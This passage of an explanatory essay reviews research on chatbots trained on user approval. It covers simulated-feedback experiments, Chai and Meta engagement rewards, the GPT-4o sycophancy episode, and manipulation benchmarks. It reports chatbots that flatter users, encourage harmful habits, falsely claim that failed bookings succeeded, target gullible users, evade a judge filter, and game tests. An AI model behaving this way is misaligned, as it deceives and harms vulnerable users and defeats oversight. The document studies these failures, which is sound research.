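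MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid harmful long-term strategies, because the agent may by chance find one whose first step looks good by itself. A longer horizon doesn't always lead to more reward, either. In one constructed problem, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

The method can't prevent harm that takes only a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write code that recognised the expected tests and returned the right answers without solving the problem. Similarly, a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear may get a good rating for that reply, so even a completely myopic learner has an incentive to flatter them.

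## Chatbots trained on user approval

How much flattery raises a chatbot's ratings depends on who rates its replies. Developers usually train a large language model to predict text and then adjust it using people's judgements of its replies. For years, most of these judgements came from paid annotators who followed written guidelines. Users also supply judgements for free when they press a thumbs-up button, send a heart or keep talking.

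In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated user feedback to see what behaviour it would produce. Their main model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is small and old by 2026 standards, but the experiment shows each step of the process.

### Learning from simulated thumbs

Each round of training had four steps:

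1. The chatbot talked to a new batch of users, played by another language model.
2. The user model rated each reply from 1 to 10. If it gave a 60% probability to an 8 and 40% to a 9, the rating was 8.4.
3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings counted as thumbs up, and the sixteenth with the lowest as thumbs down.
4. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.

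The updated chatbot then went through another round, and this repeated until ratings stopped rising. The chatbot found new behaviour only through random variation in its own replies.

These labels are much cleaner than real feedback, which is rare and erratic. They also depend on how replies rank against each other, so if users liked nearly every reply but liked flattering ones slightly more, the flattering replies would still get most of the thumbs up.

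The 128,000 starting prompts, written by the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covered four settings.

| Setting | Starting prompts | Replies rated per conversation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | 1 | To encourage harmful habits |
| Booking help | 12,800 | 2 | To hide errors, or talk users out of booking |
| Advice on a risky act | 25,600 | 2 | To play down the risks |
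| Politics | 12,800 | 1 | To agree with extreme views |

In the therapy setting, users describe a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence and want approval for giving in to it. When one simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction, was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell, the trained chatbot praised the plan as clever. In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool always fails, but users can't see this. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to continue without mentioning the failure, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea.

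Before training, Llama nearly always behaved safely, apart from some of the advice conversations and a fairly strong tendency to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of this are unrealistic. Booking tools don't always fail, and most people with an addiction don't reward a therapist for encouraging it. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce this behaviour if the feedback favours it, but it can't show how often real feedback does.

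### Gaming a rating and investing in the user

In the therapy talk and politics settings, the chatbot gives a single reply, so it could gain only from that reply's rating. It learned to game feedback in the short term, which a completely myopic learner could also have learned. Encouraging a gambler may ruin his life, but nothing that happened to him afterwards affected the chatbot's score.

In the advice setting, a user wonders whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or online bingo. After the first reply, the user either does it or doesn't. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings. Because training scored the whole conversation, the first reply got credit for the second rating.

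Suppose a candid first reply earns a rating of 7 and leads to a 6 later, while a reply that leaves out the risks earns a 6 and leads to a 9. A myopic learner would give the candid reply, but a learner with a horizon of two replies would leave out the risks, for a total of 15 instead of 13. This is an investment in the user's later state, like showing item B to raise the later reward from item A. Training considerably raised the share of users who took the risky action. Some of this effect could be short-term gaming, if users also preferred the first reply that left out the risks. Scoring each reply only by its own rating would separate short-term gaming from investment in the user's later state.

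Booking help is harder to classify. A chatbot that lies about a booking is simply gaming the rating, because the user rates it well before finding out. If it instead talks the user out of the trip, it changes what they intend to do, and it may benefit from that change immediately or at its next reply.

None of this involves a lasting change in anyone's tastes, so Williams and colleagues call it "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper changes, such as the polarisation of Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated readers. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm. They plausibly attribute this to unstable training, but the two-reply advice setting remains their only clear case of a chatbot trained to act now to influence a user's later state.

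### Two users in a hundred

In the runs described so far, every user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the therapy setting susceptible. The chatbot received notes on each user, as if from earlier conversations, that described susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave the rest sound advice.

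Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement at 9 and sound advice at 4, while everyone else rates encouragement at 2 and sound advice at 8. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart gets the highest ratings by encouraging susceptible users and giving everyone else sound advice, so training on ratings favours this behaviour.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% susceptible |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7.92 |
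| Encouragement for everyone | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 8.02 |

Targeting gains only 0.1 points, but the feedback doesn't penalize it. Paid annotators are harder to target because the chatbot usually has no information about the individual annotator and can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

Targeting improves ratings only if the chatbot can tell users apart. With these ratings, encouragement is the better choice if the chance that a user is susceptible exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. When 2% of users are susceptible, a clue must be about 59 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance that high. A note that calls someone gullible easily meets this threshold, but a vague hint might not.

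Further experiments used other clues in a population where half the users were susceptible. When the only difference between the groups was that susceptible users' notes mentioned a liking for red and the others' notes a liking for blue, the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red. When the opening messages were identical and the chatbot had to find out who was susceptible during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. But when half the users are susceptible, a clue needs to be only 1.2 times as common among them as among others to be useful for targeting, so this last result might not hold where susceptible users are rare.

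### Safety data, judges and standard tests

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix examples from publicly available safety datasets into the training data. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

The other was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried four versions, including one that gave the judge written principles and one that trained the chatbot against the rejected conversations. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere. In therapy talk and politics, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking help, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded,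 but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge often missed this, although its instructions said that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

Standard tests also missed the change. The researchers used two tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, and one of toxic language. In one sycophancy test, the chatbot answers quiz questions with and without the user's guess, and in the other it comments on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. Scores hardly changed, and those of the chatbot trained with 2% of users susceptible didn't differ from the original model's.

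Quiz questions can miss this behaviour because it depends on who the user is, and they contain no sign of a gullible user. The harmful behaviour did spread beyond its training setting, though, as when a chatbot trained on risky advice also lied about bookings. Adding safety data improved the test scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer, so a company that relied on these tests might wrongly think it had solved the problem. Checking replies to the kinds of users seen in training would work better, at least for catching open encouragement of harm, but usually only the company has those conversations.

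When asked to write out its reasoning before replying, a trained chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case it wrote that it had to validate a methamphetamine user's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". Training had involved only single replies, so the chatbot had never been rewarded for bringing a user back. Such text is poor evidence of what the training rewarded, especially since the instructions had pushed the chatbot hard to come up with motives.

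### Chai's engagement-trained chatbots

Some companies have trained or selected chatbots using feedback from real users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research did this on its app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

The chatbot was GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, further trained on novels. For each message it wrote four possible replies, and a much smaller reward model picked the one to send. The reward model had learned from users' behaviour, and the researchers compared three labels for a good reply:

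- the user carried on with the conversation
- the user didn't press the button that requests a different reply
- both of these

They randomly assigned new users to the chatbot with one of the three reward models or with none, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| Label for a good reply | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users still active on day 30 |
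|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No request for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so the best label would raise a retention rate of 10% to 13%. The margins of error for retention are about 4.5 points, too wide to rank the two best labels with confidence, but the first label clearly did worse than the third. So the label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Irvine and colleagues say in their summary that a gain of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" over 30% more retention, but in the experiment that measured both, the group with 30% more retention had conversations only 17% longer.

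The reward model covered barely more than the next message. In the version the researchers chose, a conversation counted as continuing if the user sent at least two more messages. When a new reward model lengthened conversations more than the previous best, the researchers ran a 30-day retention test on it. This amounts to an outer loop, like the one that made myopic agents cooperate in Krueger and colleagues' tests, but with a handful of candidates instead of hundreds.

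Choosing among four replies also limits what the system can do, because the chatbot itself doesn't learn. Irvine and colleagues planned to retrain both models repeatedly on the latest conversations, which would let the effects of earlier replies on users shape later replies. The paper still has placeholders in place of some figures, so its minor results deserve caution. Chai Research has cited the 30% gain in retention in its account of how it trains its models. A later paper from the company, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), still compares chatbots by retention and by average time spent per visiting user.

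A rise in retention could mean that people enjoyed the chatbot more, since the baseline was a weak model that often wrote poor replies. It could also mean that some users had grown dependent on the chatbot. The experiment didn't measure dependence or well-being.

Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise user feedback, including Chai's. They think the training could have caused the behaviour. However, companionship apps may also attract more vulnerable people, and a few cases aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

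### Hearts for Meta AI

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, went a step beyond Chai by changing the chatbot itself. They trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's assistant would get a heart from the user, then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They kept the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and the weight on safety at 0.3.

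| Weight on hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users send a heart for only about one message in a thousand, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also said goodbye when users weren't leaving, because people often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

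This is a clear case of a system gaming short-term feedback with real users. The trick probably reduces engagement, since it ends conversations. A reward that covers the rest of the session would discourage it, much as a longer horizon discourages clickbait, but could also favour keeping people talking for no good reason.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may be most open to influence. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who send more of them are more likely to return. Users whose share of hearts in first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who like the assistant may both send more hearts and return more often. The researchers name retention and trust as possible future training signals, but warn that retention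 is hard to predict from individual replies.

Earlier systems had similar problems. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues trained chatbots on signals such as the length and sentiment of users' next messages. Human judges preferred the results overall, but training on some signals also produced more undesirable replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

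The best-documented failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

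An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the total reward is the primary score plus w times the thumbs score, the flattering reply earns the higher total reward when w exceeds 0.25, despite its lower primary score. OpenAI hasn't published the weight it used, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would show how much that signal contributed.

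Before release, the company ran automated tests, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The automated tests looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard against flattery because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a model has learned in training to get thumbs up by flattering people, a test that counts thumbs up will tend to record the flattery as an improvement.

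OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give more weight to experts' impressions and, in some cases, to try new models on volunteers first.

OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, proposed a different kind of remedy, which was to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" in future. It said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. The remedy would help with flattery that people come to regret, but not with flattery that leaves them lastingly satisfied. It could also reward a chatbot for changing what satisfies people, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, who gives conspiracy theories top marks once he believes them.

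### What users approve of

Records of real conversations suggest that Bob's problem also arises in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution in some of these conversations, and in others it wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them.

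Each kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Signs that the user was severely vulnerable were more common, appearing in about one in 300. Even a rate of one in ten thousand would mean ten thousand cases a day on a service with a hundred million daily conversations.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs up more often than the average conversation. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes preferred the more harmful of the available replies, so replacing users' ratings with a trained judge may not be enough. The people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and Sharma and colleagues point out that some people may want to defer to an AI. But the user ratings support the assumption behind the simulated experiments that some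 users reward replies that may harm them.

Some users who sent messages written by Claude came back and said they regretted sending them, so feedback collected later might have penalised those replies. But most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed still held those beliefs, and would probably have given another thumbs up if asked again after a month.

People may also fail to notice that a chatbot is influencing them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants pairs of replies, one neutral and one using a manipulative tactic. Participants readily spotted false claims of authority and intrusive questions. They often missed flattery or took it for ordinary politeness, and a few preferred the manipulative replies because they found them comforting or entertaining. The sample is small, but users would be least likely to give a thumbs-down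 to tactics they don't notice or that they enjoy.

### Dependence

Sharma and colleagues also examined 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs of reliance. Some people consulted Claude before almost every decision, including whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. About a quarter had no effective support from other people. The study can't show whether Claude caused the dependence, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, and people without other support have more reason to turn to a chatbot.

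The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, after the release of new Claude models. The researchers don't attribute the increase to the models, because the people giving feedback and what they were willing to discuss may also have changed.

Random assignment can deal with some of these problems. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, links to a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI on the psychosocial effects of chatbots. Such a trial can separate the effects of using a chatbot from the tendency of lonely people to seek one out. To isolate the effects of training on approval, researchers would need to give people chatbots that differ only in how much weight their training put on user feedback. Chai and Meta have both run live tests close to this,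 but they counted return visits and hearts. These tests would show whether the users themselves had changed if they added a survey on dependence and a post-period like Google's, in which everyone gets the same chatbot.

### Manipulation over several turns

Newer benchmarks test for manipulation that develops during a conversation. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 1,000 four-turn scenarios. The scenarios concern emotional support, purchases, life plans, public issues and rules with unclear limits. GPT-4o played the user and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 tactics, such as false urgency, faked authority and encouraging dependency.

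Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average manipulation scores above 30 out of 150, significantly higher than the other nine models. More capable models generally scored higher, but GPT-5.4 was an exception. Flattering feedback was among the most common tactics, and no model flatly denied a fact. The simulated user's independence of judgement fell as the manipulation score rose.

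These scores are weaker evidence about ordinary use than they seem. In each scenario, the tested model receives a hidden instruction that sets its main objective, so a high score may partly reflect how well it follows that instruction. In further tests, DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics changed considerably with its instructions. The judge also read the models' private reasoning, which no user would see, and another language model played the user. Since the benchmark compares finished models, it can't show whether training on user feedback made any of them more manipulative.

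The therapy experiment avoids one weakness of the older sycophancy tests by describing its users' personalities and vulnerabilities. To check whether the chatbot targets gullible users, researchers could run each scenario twice, once with a gullible user and once with an independent one, and compare the replies.

### Feedback, memory and return visits today

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) defends learning from individual users, arguing that training on averaged preferences serves an average user who doesn't exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful ones, everyone gets direct answers. A chatbot that adapted to each person could explain an illness differently to a doctor and a patient. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation could enable psychological manipulation, and proposes limits that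 apply to every user whatever their preferences.

The therapy experiment is a hard case for this proposal. Its personalised chatbot served the independent users well. Universal limits could forbid it to recommend methamphetamine to anyone, but talking someone out of a trip breaks no obvious rule, and the judge model often did not flag it.

A chatbot's memory of its users makes personalisation easier, and may make targeting easier too. OpenAI said in 2025 that users' saved memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that they generally did. It gave no figures, and didn't say whether the effect was stronger for some kinds of people.

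Companies have said little about what they reward. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) stated that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but does look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI takes a return visit as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, though it can equally be a sign of habit. The video service Kuaishou also rewarded its recommender for return visits. OpenAI's statement doesn't specify whether the company only monitors return visits, uses them to choose which model to release, or trains on them, and these uses differ greatly.

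Public information supports only a few conclusions about the newest models. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback is still central to training chatbots, alongside written principles and artificial data. OpenAI and Meta have both trained models on feedback from their users. Neither has disclosed how much weight this feedback has in its current models, or whether those models treat susceptible users differently. An outsider could test for different treatment by posing as different users, but only the companies can say what they rewarded in training.
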